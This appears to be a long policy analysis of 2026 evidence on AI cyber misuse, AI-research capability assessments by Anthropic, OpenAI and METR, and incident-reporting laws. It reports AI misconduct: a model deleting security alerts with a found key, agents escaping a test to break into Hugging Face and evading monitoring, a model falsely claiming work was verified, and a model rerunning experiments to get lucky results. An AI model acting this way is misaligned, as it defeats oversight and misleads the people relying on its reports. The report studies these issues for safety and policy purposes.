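Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote that outsiders still did not know how often people had intervened, how reliable Claude's output was, or which tasks standard tools could have done just as well. Klein conceded part of this. He called the campaign the most autonomous misuse Anthropic had seen, but said that it was not fully automatic and that a person reviewed Claude's findings before it moved on to the next step.

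TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked* reported that some researchers suspected Anthropic's report was marketing. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told a US senator alarmed by the report that people who wanted "regulatory capture" were manipulating him. A company that sells AI gains from making it look powerful, and the first version of Anthropic's summary overstated Claude's speed, claiming thousands of requests per second. The next day the company corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second. These are good reasons to want outside confirmation, though Anthropic also published details that make its model look less impressive, such as Claude's invented findings.

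Anthropic agreed with its critics that the tools were ordinary. VentureBeat's *How Anthropic's AI was jailbroken to become a weapon* attributed the attack's sophistication to how the group coordinated them. The campaign is therefore weak evidence that Claude could discover previously unknown flaws, but much better evidence that it could use familiar methods through most of a long operation. Easterly's question about standard tools remains open because answering it would require running the same operation with conventional automation and comparing the results.

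### What misuse data can measure

A successful misuse case proves that a particular combination of people, scaffold and model could do something, but it doesn't show how much each contributed. To find out, investigators would ideally compare the same operators with and without the model, and then give the model to less skilled operators. Klein's estimate of a ten-person team is an informal version of the first comparison.

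There is some evidence on the second. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) analysed 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. It scored each account's risk from 0 to 100, based on the user, the model's contribution and the possible harm. Users' technical skill had a correlation of only 0.28 with the rest of the score, so it accounted for less than a tenth of its variation. However, Claude graded skill from the users' prompts and tools, and might have underrated experts who gave short, simple commands.

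The espionage group received the maximum risk score of 100, although it used 30 catalogued attack techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk accounts and fewer than several low-risk ones. Guru and colleagues attribute the difference to how the group's scaffold linked the techniques. This supports the view that skilled people improved the result, even if their skill lay more in organising the model than in hacking by hand. The group's use of Claude deep inside a network was also unusual, since only 54 of the 832 accounts used it to move from one compromised machine to another.

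Misuse data includes only the cases that a developer detects, and this can distort trends. Guru and colleagues found that the share of accounts with at least medium risk rose from 33.5% in the first half of the year to 56.1% in the second. If *s* is the true share of such accounts, and *d*ₕ and *d*ₗ are the probabilities of detecting a higher-risk and a lower-risk account, then

observed odds = [*s* / (1 − *s*)] · (*d*ₕ / *d*ₗ)

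The observed odds rose from about 0.50 to 1.28. If *s* had stayed the same, a rise of about two and a half times in the detection rate of higher-risk accounts relative to other accounts would have produced the whole increase. Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. They note that attackers also asked for more help inside networks, but better detection of serious attackers could also explain this. They included only accounts with enough recorded detail to classify, which probably favours longer and more active operations.

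Anthropic may never investigate an attacker who gives up after a few refusals, and it cannot count the groups that tried to build a similar scaffold and failed. The published cases are therefore weak evidence of how often a typical attacker would succeed. They may also understate what the best attackers can do, because the most careful ones avoid detection and a ban cuts an operation short. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suspected that the espionage group wanted to be seen, since it could have used a private model instead of an American company's product. If she is right, quieter groups may have done as much without anyone noticing.

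### The threat reports of 2026

By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same way of working among state-linked groups, criminals and individuals. Its *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, and states that these were chosen as the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

| Operators | Reported scale | What Claude contributed |
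|---|---|---|
| A Russian-speaking espionage group | More than 20 organisations targeted | Helped at every stage and revised malware that security products had recognised |
| Chinese-speaking operators, including two undergraduates | About 50 organisations targeted | Searched for unknown software flaws around the clock |
| A suspected affiliate of the criminal group ShinyHunters | Data from about 200 customers of one software company | Did nearly all the work of collecting access details for over 40 companies in about 34 hours |
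| A French-speaking political activist | At least four websites taken over through one flaw | Helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw |

The Chinese-speaking group's work is more directly relevant to cyber thresholds than the 2025 campaign. The group found several previously unknown flaws in a major security product and confirmed them in its own laboratory. One automated search produced more than a dozen possible zero-days in a month, though some may have proved harmless. Anthropic's 2025 list of worrying cyber abilities included finding zero-days, and the group did this with models that Anthropic sold to the public.

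The cases only partly support Anthropic's conclusion that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. The Russian-speaking group matches public descriptions of an established state-linked group, and one of the Chinese students had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking. The activist better illustrates one person doing what once took a team, but also built specialised tools. Stronger support comes from Anthropic's observation that anyone can now download scaffolds similar to the one the 2025 group had to build. Attackers can then use software to do much of the organising that once required skilled people, and evaluators can test models with the same software.

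None of the cyber cases involved Mythos or Fable. Anthropic says safeguards greatly reduce both models' ability to perform harmful cyber tasks. The models may also be absent from the cases because access to Mythos is restricted, Fable was released recently, or misuse went undetected, so their absence is not evidence that they are less capable.

OpenAI's reports give less information about hacking ability. Its October report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), said that attackers were adding AI to old methods and gaining speed rather than new offensive abilities. The case studies in its February report, *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026), mostly concern scams and covert influence operations. In one operation described in its *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026), the users had ChatGPT write social media posts, help automate logins and edit their work reports. The contrast with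 Anthropic's cases could reflect different customers, detection methods or choices about what to publish, so it is a poor basis for comparing the companies' models.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that attackers may use different AI models at different stages of an operation, in which case each developer's records contain only part of it. An attacker using stolen access can hide even that part. The French-speaking activist worked for a month entirely through other customers' accounts, mixing malicious requests with the owners' ordinary traffic.

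## Ability to do AI research: staff experience against saturated benchmarks

Anthropic can ask its own researchers how much Claude helps them, whereas it had to infer from traffic records how much Claude had helped a group of spies. The researchers do the work that Anthropic's thresholds for automated AI research describe, and by 2026 their experience carried more weight than test scores. Most of this evidence is incidental because it comes from ordinary work, even when Anthropic deliberately collects it through a survey.

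### Thresholds that describe a job

A model that can do AI research could help build its successor, which could then do more of the research. Anthropic is concerned that progress would become too fast for its methods of assessing and reducing risk.

In February 2026, Anthropic tracked three levels of ability to do AI research. The first was a checkpoint for models that could do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. A model would reach the next level, AI R&D-4, if it could "fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only Researcher at Anthropic". The company would then have to apply ASL-3 security and explain how it had reduced the risks from a model pursuing its own goals. The highest level, AI R&D-5, was the ability to dramatically accelerate progress, and Anthropic had not yet worked out detailed safeguards for it.

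By April, Anthropic had changed the wording. A model now meets the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI dramatically speeds up progress, for example by doubling its pace. Only acceleration caused by AI counts, so progress that doubled because the company hired more people or bought more chips would not meet the threshold.

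OpenAI also defines its levels in terms of work. A model reaches High if it helps every researcher as much as a mid-career engineer would. It reaches Critical if it is a superhuman researcher or if it makes progress five times faster for several months. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the speed test would trigger too late, after about three years' worth of progress. If "several" means seven, the test would trigger after 35 months' worth. The objection doesn't apply to the superhuman researcher test, which a model could meet before the seven months were up.

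The same critique proposes halting development when METR's 50% time horizon passes two months. That rule would be clearer if time horizons that long could be measured, but METR already considers estimates above 16 hours unreliable.

### Why the benchmarks stopped settling the question

Testing directly whether a model could replace an employee would take months. Anthropic instead used shorter research tasks as rule-out tests, reasoning that a model that failed them could not do the job. The table gives some of the results for Claude Opus 4.6.

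| Task | Opus 4.6 | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Speeding up low-level code for AI chips | 190 times faster, or 427 with an experimental scaffold | 300 times, about 40 hours of expert work |
| Speeding up the training of a small language model | 34 times faster | 4 times, about 4 to 8 hours of expert work |
| A second suite of research tasks | 0.612 | 0.6, the rule-out mark |
| Writing a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language (complex tests) | 65.8% | 90%, about 40 hours of expert work |
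| 45 harder software engineering problems | 21.2 solved on average | 22.5, the mark for the checkpoint |

Opus 4.6 passed most of the score thresholds on the research tests, so Anthropic concluded that those tests could no longer rule out AI R&D-4. But it fell just short on the software problems, which were meant to show whether a model had reached the easier checkpoint. The order in which a model passes these tests is evidently a poor guide to how close it is to doing a whole job.

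Bayes' rule shows what a saturated test loses:

odds after a pass = odds before × P(pass | above the threshold) / P(pass | below it)

Suppose models above the threshold pass a test 95% of the time and models below it pass 20% of the time. A pass then multiplies the odds that a model is above the threshold by almost five. Once models below the threshold pass 90% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 1.06. A pass is then almost no evidence that the model is above the threshold, and a developer would be wrong to treat it as proof of danger.

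Outside evaluators had the same difficulty. METR (2026) reported in February that even its enlarged collection of tasks was nearly saturated.

### The survey on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 members of its technical staff. The question was whether three months of improvements to Opus 4.6's scaffold and tools would more likely than not make it a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought the model could already do the job.

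Anthropic then contacted the five who had given the higher answers. Those answers were hard to reconcile with some of their others; for instance, some of the five doubted that the model could manage week-long tasks even with human help. Anthropic found that each of the five had either been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or was more pessimistic on reflection. It summarised the survey as 0 of 16.

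Anthropic used a survey because it thought that measuring a model's effect on real research could be more accurate and cheaper than building another fixed set of tasks. It had previously surveyed mainly heavy users, but this time it included people in infrastructure and maintenance, because heavy users may have work that is unusually easy to automate. It acknowledged, however, that people who seldom use a model know less about what it can do.

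The comments were more informative than the count. Staff reported that, with some guidance, Opus 4.6 sometimes finished a week's entry-level work in less than a day. But it missed simple solutions, struggled to revise a plan when it learned something new, and lost track of large bodies of code. Anthropic also identified many real research tasks that the model failed but a junior researcher would have found straightforward.

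Anthropic called this rule-out "more tenuous than for any previous model", so as a precaution it wrote the sabotage risk report that AI R&D-4 would have required. This limited the damage a mistaken survey could do, because the report was the main extra safeguard and no longer depended on the survey's result.

### What the answers could support

In *Claude Opus 4.6*, Mowshowitz responded to the survey with "Yikes". He agreed that Anthropic could release the model under ASL-3 and thought other developers' systems were worse, but he wrote that the procedure for making such decisions had broken down.

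METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) gives the fullest criticism. METR saw the questionnaire and objected to the available answers, the lowest of which was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 people had put the chance at 40%, the result would still have been 0 of 16, and few people would say that a 40% chance rules something out.

METR also thought the wording might have encouraged low answers. Employees saw ASL-4 in the survey's title and read in its introduction that their answers would help to rule the level in or out. The main question appeared in a table about abilities that "we don't expect to see" within three months. Employees may also have had reasons to answer cautiously or generously, since they worked for the company that wanted to release the model.

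METR learned that one of the five people Anthropic contacted had never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people put the chance below 50% and one gave no direct answer. METR had seen only summaries of the conversations, but found no reason in them to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. METR expected Anthropic to correct its report.

METR considered the sample a smaller problem. Still, if the 16 respondents were a random sample of technical staff, the five higher answers would be compatible with anywhere from 11% to 59% of all staff answering that way. More respondents would narrow that range but wouldn't clarify what any one respondent meant by "unlikely".

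METR's last objection was to the threshold. AI could speed up progress dramatically without completely replacing anyone, for example by doing all the engineering and experiments while people chose the direction.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on its own tests and on incidental evidence, since customers had used Opus 4.6 for months without any credible report that it had substantially automated a dangerous field of research. A company that had automated its research might keep quiet, but the lack of reports from so many users is more informative than 16 ambiguous answers. METR's review was also limited because Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though Anthropic made no redactions.

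### How later assessments used staff experience

In April, Anthropic surveyed 18 people about Claude Mythos Preview. One thought it could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on its scaffold. Anthropic suspected these numbers would fall if it discussed the question with the respondents, but this time it did not.

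The first answers were therefore almost the same for both models, five of 16 and five of 18. The published totals rose from zero to more than a quarter mostly because Anthropic decided not to follow up, rather than because staff opinion had changed. The question had also become less relevant, because the new threshold concerned replacing all the researchers rather than a junior one.

Anthropic concluded that Mythos Preview had not reached the threshold mainly because of its staff's daily experience with the model. Its Responsible Scaling Officer, who oversees the policy, talked to employees, watched how research was going and judged that the model was not close to replacing them. Anthropic admitted that outsiders would find it hard to see the basis for this judgement, and published examples of the model's failures. In one, Mythos Preview ran about 160 further experiments on code it had finished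 optimising, mostly repeating the same measurement to get a better result by chance.

Anthropic's June assessment of Mythos 5 had no separate section on a survey. Daily use was still the main evidence that the model could not replace staff, and Anthropic now drew its examples from a sample of 886 uses. It found 41 in which the model stated an unverified guess as fact, and 16 in which it wrongly reported that work was finished or checked. In one case, Mythos 5 told an employee that a reporting tool was verified "end-to-end" although it had not run the tool, which failed as soon as the employee tried it.

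These counts are more useful than a few anecdotes because they show how common each failure was, but they lack a comparison with people. Junior researchers also sometimes report work as checked when it isn't, and 16 times in 886 might be better or worse than their average. Anthropic also published four sessions of roughly median value, which gives a fairer picture than failures alone.

### METR's trial, where use fell short of the benchmarks

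In most of the incidents of 2026, models did more in use than their ratings suggested. METR found the opposite in a 2025 randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers listed 246 tasks from their own projects and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI allowed or forbidden.

The developers expected AI to make them faster, but tasks took them 19% longer when they could use it. METR (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 2% to 39% longer. Bowley (2026) notes in *METR's developer productivity research* that the developers thought AI was speeding them up.

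A benchmark usually gives a model a self-contained problem and an automatic check. The trial gave AI to people who already knew their projects well and counted all the time they spent, including prompting the model and correcting its work. A model can do well on a benchmark without saving such people any time.

The result does not prove that the models lacked ability, because better tools or more practice might have produced a gain. Disappointing results in use, like a failed test, do not set an upper bound on capability. In an account of how it communicates its findings, METR (2025) thought the more reliable lesson was that people are bad at estimating how much AI speeds them up. It suspected that the simpler claim, that AI slows developers down, might not be true.

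METR cited this lesson when it doubted Anthropic's survey. But the developers in the trial overrated AI's help, and if Anthropic's staff made the same mistake about Opus 4.6, the model was further from the threshold than they thought. METR especially doubted that staff could judge what a model they had barely used might do with better tools, and they could err in either direction on that.

### The follow-up that people would not join

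The 19% slowdown was measured with the tools of early 2025. In August of that year, METR began a larger trial and collected over 800 tasks from 57 developers. Ten of them had taken part in the earlier trial, and they now took 18% less time with AI than without it. The 47 new developers took 4% less. Neither result was statistically significant. The intervals ran from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers, and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

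METR considers the data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to participate. Developers who ran several agents at once found it hard to say how long any one task had taken.

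One participant avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take two hours each by hand, on which AI saves 5%, and one task that AI cuts from 20 hours to two. AI reduces the total time by about half, from 38 hours to 19.1. If the developer holds back the long task, the measured saving is only 5%.

METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low and that AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), put the overall speed-up at 6%, with a range of 5% to 25% depending on the context. It can't account for the tasks that nobody submitted. Bowley warned against posts that presented the 18% figure as a new finding.

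The refusals are incidental evidence. People who turn down paid work on their own projects because they would have to do half of it without AI must value AI highly. But their preference doesn't show that AI speeds them up, since the first trial found that developers could value a tool that slowed them down.

### How OpenAI rated GPT-5.6

OpenAI relied on tests where Anthropic relied on staff. It had replaced its old tests for self-improvement because one was becoming saturated and another contained problems that nobody could have solved under the test conditions. According to OpenAI, five new ones covered more realistic work:

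- finding 41 real bugs that had taken its researchers hours or days to fix
- writing fast low-level code for its own hardware
- speeding up the training of a small language model
- improving an existing model within five hours on one chip
- solving 72 problems in the style of machine-learning competitions.

Sol and Terra did better than GPT-5.5 at debugging and training, but OpenAI noted that they solved only some of the debugging tasks and often fell back on a few familiar strategies when improving an existing model. It added that the small training task didn't show that they could design or run training at the scale of a leading model. OpenAI concluded that all three GPT-5.6 models were below the High threshold.

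OpenAI set an indicative threshold for each of its biology tests, but its discussion of the five tests here includes none. Although readers can see that the models had weaknesses, they cannot tell what score would have changed the rating. In the small training task, for example, the score is the share of training time saved. The best human solution scored 72.38%, which makes training about 3.6 times as fast, but OpenAI did not say whether a model that matched it would be rated High.

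METR's judgement that Sol would not enable fully automated AI research was only limited evidence that Sol was less useful than a mid-career engineer, because a model can be that useful without automating everything. The obvious evidence would be how much OpenAI's researchers got done with Sol, but OpenAI reported no survey or other measure of this. OpenAI did at least involve an outside evaluator. *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* had complained that nobody outside the company assessed GPT-5.5 in this area.

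### From faster work to faster progress

Developers also publish figures on how much AI speeds up their staff's work. In the February survey, Anthropic's staff put the productivity gain from Opus 4.6 at between 30% and 700%, with a median of 100% (a doubling). For Mythos Preview, the average was about four times their productivity without AI. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported an eightfold rise in lines of code per engineer per day by the second quarter of 2026, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the real gain, because lines of code measure quantity rather than quality.

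Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examined what the fourfold figure meant. Read straightforwardly, it means that AI helps Anthropic as much as if every technical employee worked four times as fast without it. Redwood wrote that, if this were true, it would expect powerful AI far sooner, and asked for better estimates.

Anthropic argued that the gain did not cross its threshold because research also needs computing power to try ideas at scale. It estimated that overall progress had less than doubled, and that doubling it would take a productivity gain about ten times as large. Suppose that progress rises with productivity *u* as *u*^ε. If it takes a gain of about 40 times to double progress, then

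ε = ln 2 / ln 40 ≈ 0.19

and a fourfold gain speeds up progress by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. If ε were 0.5, the same fourfold gain would double progress and meet the threshold. The classification therefore depends heavily on a number for which Anthropic published no value, as well as on staff estimates of the kind that METR had found unreliable.

Anthropic also measured progress directly, with an index that combines many benchmarks. With Mythos Preview, its models were improving between 1.86 and 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where it divided the data. Anthropic attributed the speed-up to human research. It interviewed the people behind the main advances, who said that AI had given them no significant help. It also noted that any help would have come from earlier models, so the speed-up was weak evidence of what Mythos Preview could contribute.

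Mythos 5 produced another jump of similar size, which Anthropic took as evidence that progress was not accelerating further. That is reasonable, but if progress had already sped up with Mythos Preview, a second similar jump doesn't show that it had slowed to its earlier pace. Anthropic also cited unpublished internal measures that showed no sustained doubling due to AI.

### Whether developers check both kinds of evidence equally

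Anthropic questioned the five people who thought Opus 4.6 might replace a researcher and none of the 11 who thought it wouldn't. This could lower the number of worrying answers but not raise it. Some of the 11 may also have misread the question, perhaps by imagining a more senior researcher.

In Mythos Preview's first weeks, employees claimed several times that it had made a major research contribution by itself. Anthropic investigated each claim and found that the contribution was real, but smaller than it had seemed or of a different kind. Sometimes the model had reliably carried out a person's plan rather than discovering anything. Anthropic acknowledged that checking only positive claims introduces some selection bias, because it would miss contributions that people had underrated.

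When the purpose is to rule out a risk, a wrongly reassuring answer is more dangerous than a wrongly alarming one, so a developer that can check only one side should check the reassuring answers. Anthropic did have grounds to question claims that a model can replace a researcher. Such claims are surprising and have large consequences, and the answers it received were contradictory.

OpenAI, by contrast, dropped a test whose unsolvable problems had made its models look weaker than they were. Anthropic similarly used an experimental scaffold that more than doubled Opus 4.6's best result on the chip code. Neither company is always lenient, but both did this more demanding work on tests, while the assessment of Opus 4.6 rested mainly on staff opinion.

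Anthropic could correct much of the imbalance with little effort. METR recommended more respondents, neutral wording, and either a free choice of percentage or an option such as "Very unlikely within 3 mo (<1% chance)". Anthropic could also follow up with everyone, or with a random selection from both sides. Following up with all 16 people would have meant 11 more conversations.

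## What commitments and laws require after a contradicting event

Anthropic could decide for itself whose survey answers to check, and developers in the United States long had the same freedom over their other safety commitments. In January 2026, however, a California law began requiring the largest developers to comply with the frameworks they publish. The first public dispute under the law began within weeks and concerned GPT-5.3-Codex, an OpenAI coding model.

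### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing autonomy test

GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI released as High in cybersecurity. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (5 February 2026), no earlier model had passed the thresholds on all three of the company's cyber tests. On the most realistic test, a set of simulated networks, GPT-5.3-Codex completed 12 of 15 scenarios, compared with 8 for its predecessor. OpenAI wasn't certain that the model had High ability but could not rule it out.

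A model that is good at hacking could also be dangerous inside the company that developed it, if it were inclined to sabotage research or copy itself elsewhere. OpenAI's framework seemed to require safeguards against this for internal use of any model rated High in cybersecurity. In the system card, OpenAI called that wording ambiguous and said it had meant to require the safeguards only when High cyber ability occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. OpenAI had no evidence that GPT-5.3-Codex had long-range autonomy, but it also had no robust test or threshold for it and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench.

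OpenAI therefore applied opposite burdens of proof to the two abilities. It treated High cyber ability as present because it could not rule that out, but treated long-range autonomy as absent because its proxy tests had not demonstrated it. The cautious cyber rating triggered safeguards against misuse by customers but, under OpenAI's reading, not the safeguards for internal use.

Some evidence in the same system card pointed the other way. OpenAI wrote that the model's results on the simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". In one scenario, the model set off so many security alerts that the system stopped it from finishing. It then found a key in a log and used it to delete the alerts. CAISI saw the model make progress on hard cyber tasks over tens of hours and more than 50 million tokens. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, scored the model's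 ability to sabotage other models at 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.66 for its predecessor. Apollo found little covert deception, but warned that the gain might weaken safety arguments that rely on a model's inability to cause harm. This evidence doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex could carry out a long act of sabotage alone, but without a threshold, nobody could say how much evidence would be enough.

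*OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports the complaint that followed, in which the Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without the safeguards against misalignment that its framework required. The group argued that OpenAI could not prove the model lacked autonomy, since a less advanced predecessor already led benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. It also said OpenAI should have fixed any unclear wording before the release. Nathan Calvin of Encode read the documents and did not find them ambiguous.

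OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied with the law. A spokesperson said the model had gone through the full testing process and had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, a conclusion that internal experts and the Safety Advisory Group had confirmed.

OpenAI's reading is plausible as an account of the risk, because sabotage probably requires both abilities. It is less convincing as an account of what the framework required, since OpenAI conceded that the published wording could be read more strictly. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), usually called SB 53, excuses misleading statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable at the time, but it has no such exception for failing to comply with a framework. A court would therefore have to decide what the framework meant, and OpenAI's good intentions might not excuse a breach.

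The dispute came up again in July, when some of the same critics questioned OpenAI's ratings after the Hugging Face break-in. The break-in involved different models, so it doesn't show that GPT-5.3-Codex was autonomous in February. But it was close to the situation the safeguards were meant for, because models with strong cyber ability had worked for days inside OpenAI's systems without anyone directing them.

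### The rules compared

New York has passed the *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and Illinois has passed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), both modelled partly on California's law. Both take effect on 1 January 2027. All three laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and most of their duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

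Article 55 of the European Union's AI Act sets duties for providers of the most capable general-purpose models. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) gives more detail on how providers can meet these duties on safety and security. Signing the code is voluntary, and providers can show compliance in other ways.

| Rule | What a developer must report | Deadline | Does an incident require a new assessment? | Does it cover models used only internally? |
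|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | Serious incidents | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Yes, under the code, if it undermines the earlier conclusion | Doubtful |
| California, SB 53 | Very serious harm, or certain deception of the developer | 15 days | No | Yes |
| New York, RAISE Act | Same as California | 72 hours | No | Yes, if developed or operated in New York |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Same as California | 72 hours | No | Yes |
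| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Loss of control, concealment, resistance to shutdown or major unintended harm, outside testing | 15 days | No | Unclear |

### What triggers a report

The three state laws share a definition of a "critical safety incident", which covers four kinds of event:

- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk causes actual harm
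- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Most of the definition therefore depends on harm that has already happened. An event that reveals a dangerous ability but hurts nobody, like most of the 2026 incidents, can count only under the fourth heading.

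The Hugging Face break-in shows how narrow that heading is. The agents got around OpenAI's controls, and Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that the secrets they read included credentials for the tool that had raised the June alert. But OpenAI could argue that breaking through a barrier is different from deceiving the people who built it. Mythos 5's attempt to trick a software maintainer during AISI's tests is even harder to fit under the heading, because the maintainer was an outsider and the definition mentions only the developer.

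The fourth heading also excludes behaviour in an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". That exclusion would probably not have excused OpenAI from reporting the break-in, because nobody had set up ExploitGym to test whether models would evade OpenAI's monitoring.

The EU has a lower bar for harm. The AI Act's definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to one person's health, to property or to the environment. The code requires a first report within two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and within five for a serious cybersecurity breach, and allows longer for other harms. A break-in at another company would fit the cybersecurity category fairly well. However, Latham & Watkins' *EU AI Act GPAI Model Obligations in Force* criticises the code for leaving the criteria for reporting serious incidents unclear.

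A reporting deadline also has little effect if the people who know the facts haven't put them together. In New York, the 72 hours begin when a developer determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to form a reasonable belief that it has. The OpenAI leaders who handled the July response, for example, had not heard of the agents' message board. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the European Commission is concerned that early evidence of an incident is often scattered and easily lost. The Commission wants providers to record relevant information continuously, before a serious incident occurs, and says that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing.

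### What triggers a new assessment

None of the three state laws requires a developer to reassess a model when its behaviour contradicts its classification. Developers must review their frameworks at least once a year and publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a new or substantially modified model. New evidence about an unchanged model creates no duty to publish anything. The summaries cover only assessments made under the framework, and no state law requires a system card to mention an unplanned event such as the compromise of OpenAI's package service in June.

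The laws do have an indirect effect. A framework must describe how the developer responds to critical safety incidents, and the developer must then do what it has promised. If OpenAI moved its September commitment on safety cases into its framework, failing to start a plan to pause training after learning of a new security flaw could become a violation. But the developer chooses what to promise, and because a prosecutor can enforce a detailed promise, a company can limit its legal risk by saying little about reopening classifications.

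ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) explains that the EU code by Samwald and colleagues requires signatories to give the EU's AI Office a report on a model's risks and safeguards before placing the model on the market. Signatories must update that report if they have reasonable grounds to think that their case for the risks being acceptable has been materially undermined. The code's examples of such grounds include serious incidents and near misses involving the same model or a similar one.

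This comes closer than any of the other rules to requiring a developer to reopen a classification. Near misses count, so nobody has to be hurt first. The reference to similar models could also matter for GPT-5.6 Sol, because OpenAI would have to address whether the research model that led the July attack was similar enough to count. But the signatory decides whether its own case has been undermined, at least until the AI Office asks, and an update could conclude that the original rating was right.

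An employee who thinks a rating is wrong has some protection in California. SB 53 bars developers from retaliating against staff who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, and it requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. The protection covers people responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, which might not include an on-call engineer who notices strange traffic.

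### Models that a company never releases

The state laws are stronger on internal models. They define a frontier model by the computing power used to train it and do not mention release, so OpenAI's research model would count if its training used enough. Frameworks must cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. Large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The incident forms include a question about whether internal use was involved.

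The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly concern models that a provider places on the EU market. Article 55 also mentions risks from development, so it arguably applies to a model that a company is preparing to sell, but much less clearly to one it never intends to sell. Constantin reported in August that Europe's reporting rules might not cover the research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack. Whether EU law applied could therefore depend on whether OpenAI ever planned to release that model. The rules would more clearly cover Sol's small part in the attack if OpenAI was offering Sol in the EU at the time.

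Europe can require a developer to reassess a model, but that duty may not cover internal models. California's rules cover internal models but don't require reassessment, so the developer of the research model may have had no duty to reassess it under either set of rules.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI admitted responsibility for the break-in, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). The bill would require large AI companies to be able to shut down their most powerful systems and to report certain incidents. After an incident, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order a proportionate response, up to a full shutdown. Ignoring an order could cost a company $20 million a day.

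The sponsors cited the break-in as an example of the danger. But the bill counts an event as a "covered incident" only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models* concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and TechRepublic's *Congress Moves on AI Kill Switch After OpenAI Security Incident* also doubted the break-in would qualify. The sponsors probably hadn't foreseen this, since the draft is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack, according to Virtualization & Cloud Review's *Just Before Hugging Face Breach, AI Kill Switch Bill Was Introduced* (2026).

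The exclusion would leave out most of the serious incidents of 2026.

| Incident | Setting | Would the exclusion apply? |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | OpenAI's cyber test | Probably |
| Four intrusions by Claude models | Cyber exercises for Anthropic | Probably |
| Unauthorised actions by Mythos 5 and Sol | AISI's cyber test | Probably |
| Agents getting onto the internet in May | Training | Probably not |
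| Agent questioning an outside chatbot in September | Training | Probably not |
| Sol deleting the wrong virtual machines | Staff use | No |

The last three events would still have to meet the rest of the definition, which includes a "loss-of-control scenario" where a system pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend. If they met it, a company would have to report an agent that consulted a chatbot but not hundreds of agents that broke into another company.

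One could argue for a narrower reading of the exclusion, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a "controlled environment" and OpenAI no longer controlled the environment once its agents had escaped. However, the bill does not define "other structured testing" or require a controlled environment for it, so a company could rely on that phrase instead.

Some exclusion is sensible because testers deliberately provoke models into sabotage and concealment, and reporting every case would overwhelm the department and discourage careful testing. California's approach is better because it excludes only the behaviour that an evaluation was designed to elicit. Congress could also limit the exclusion to events whose effects stay inside the test environment. Under either wording, the exclusion would no longer cover the July break-in.

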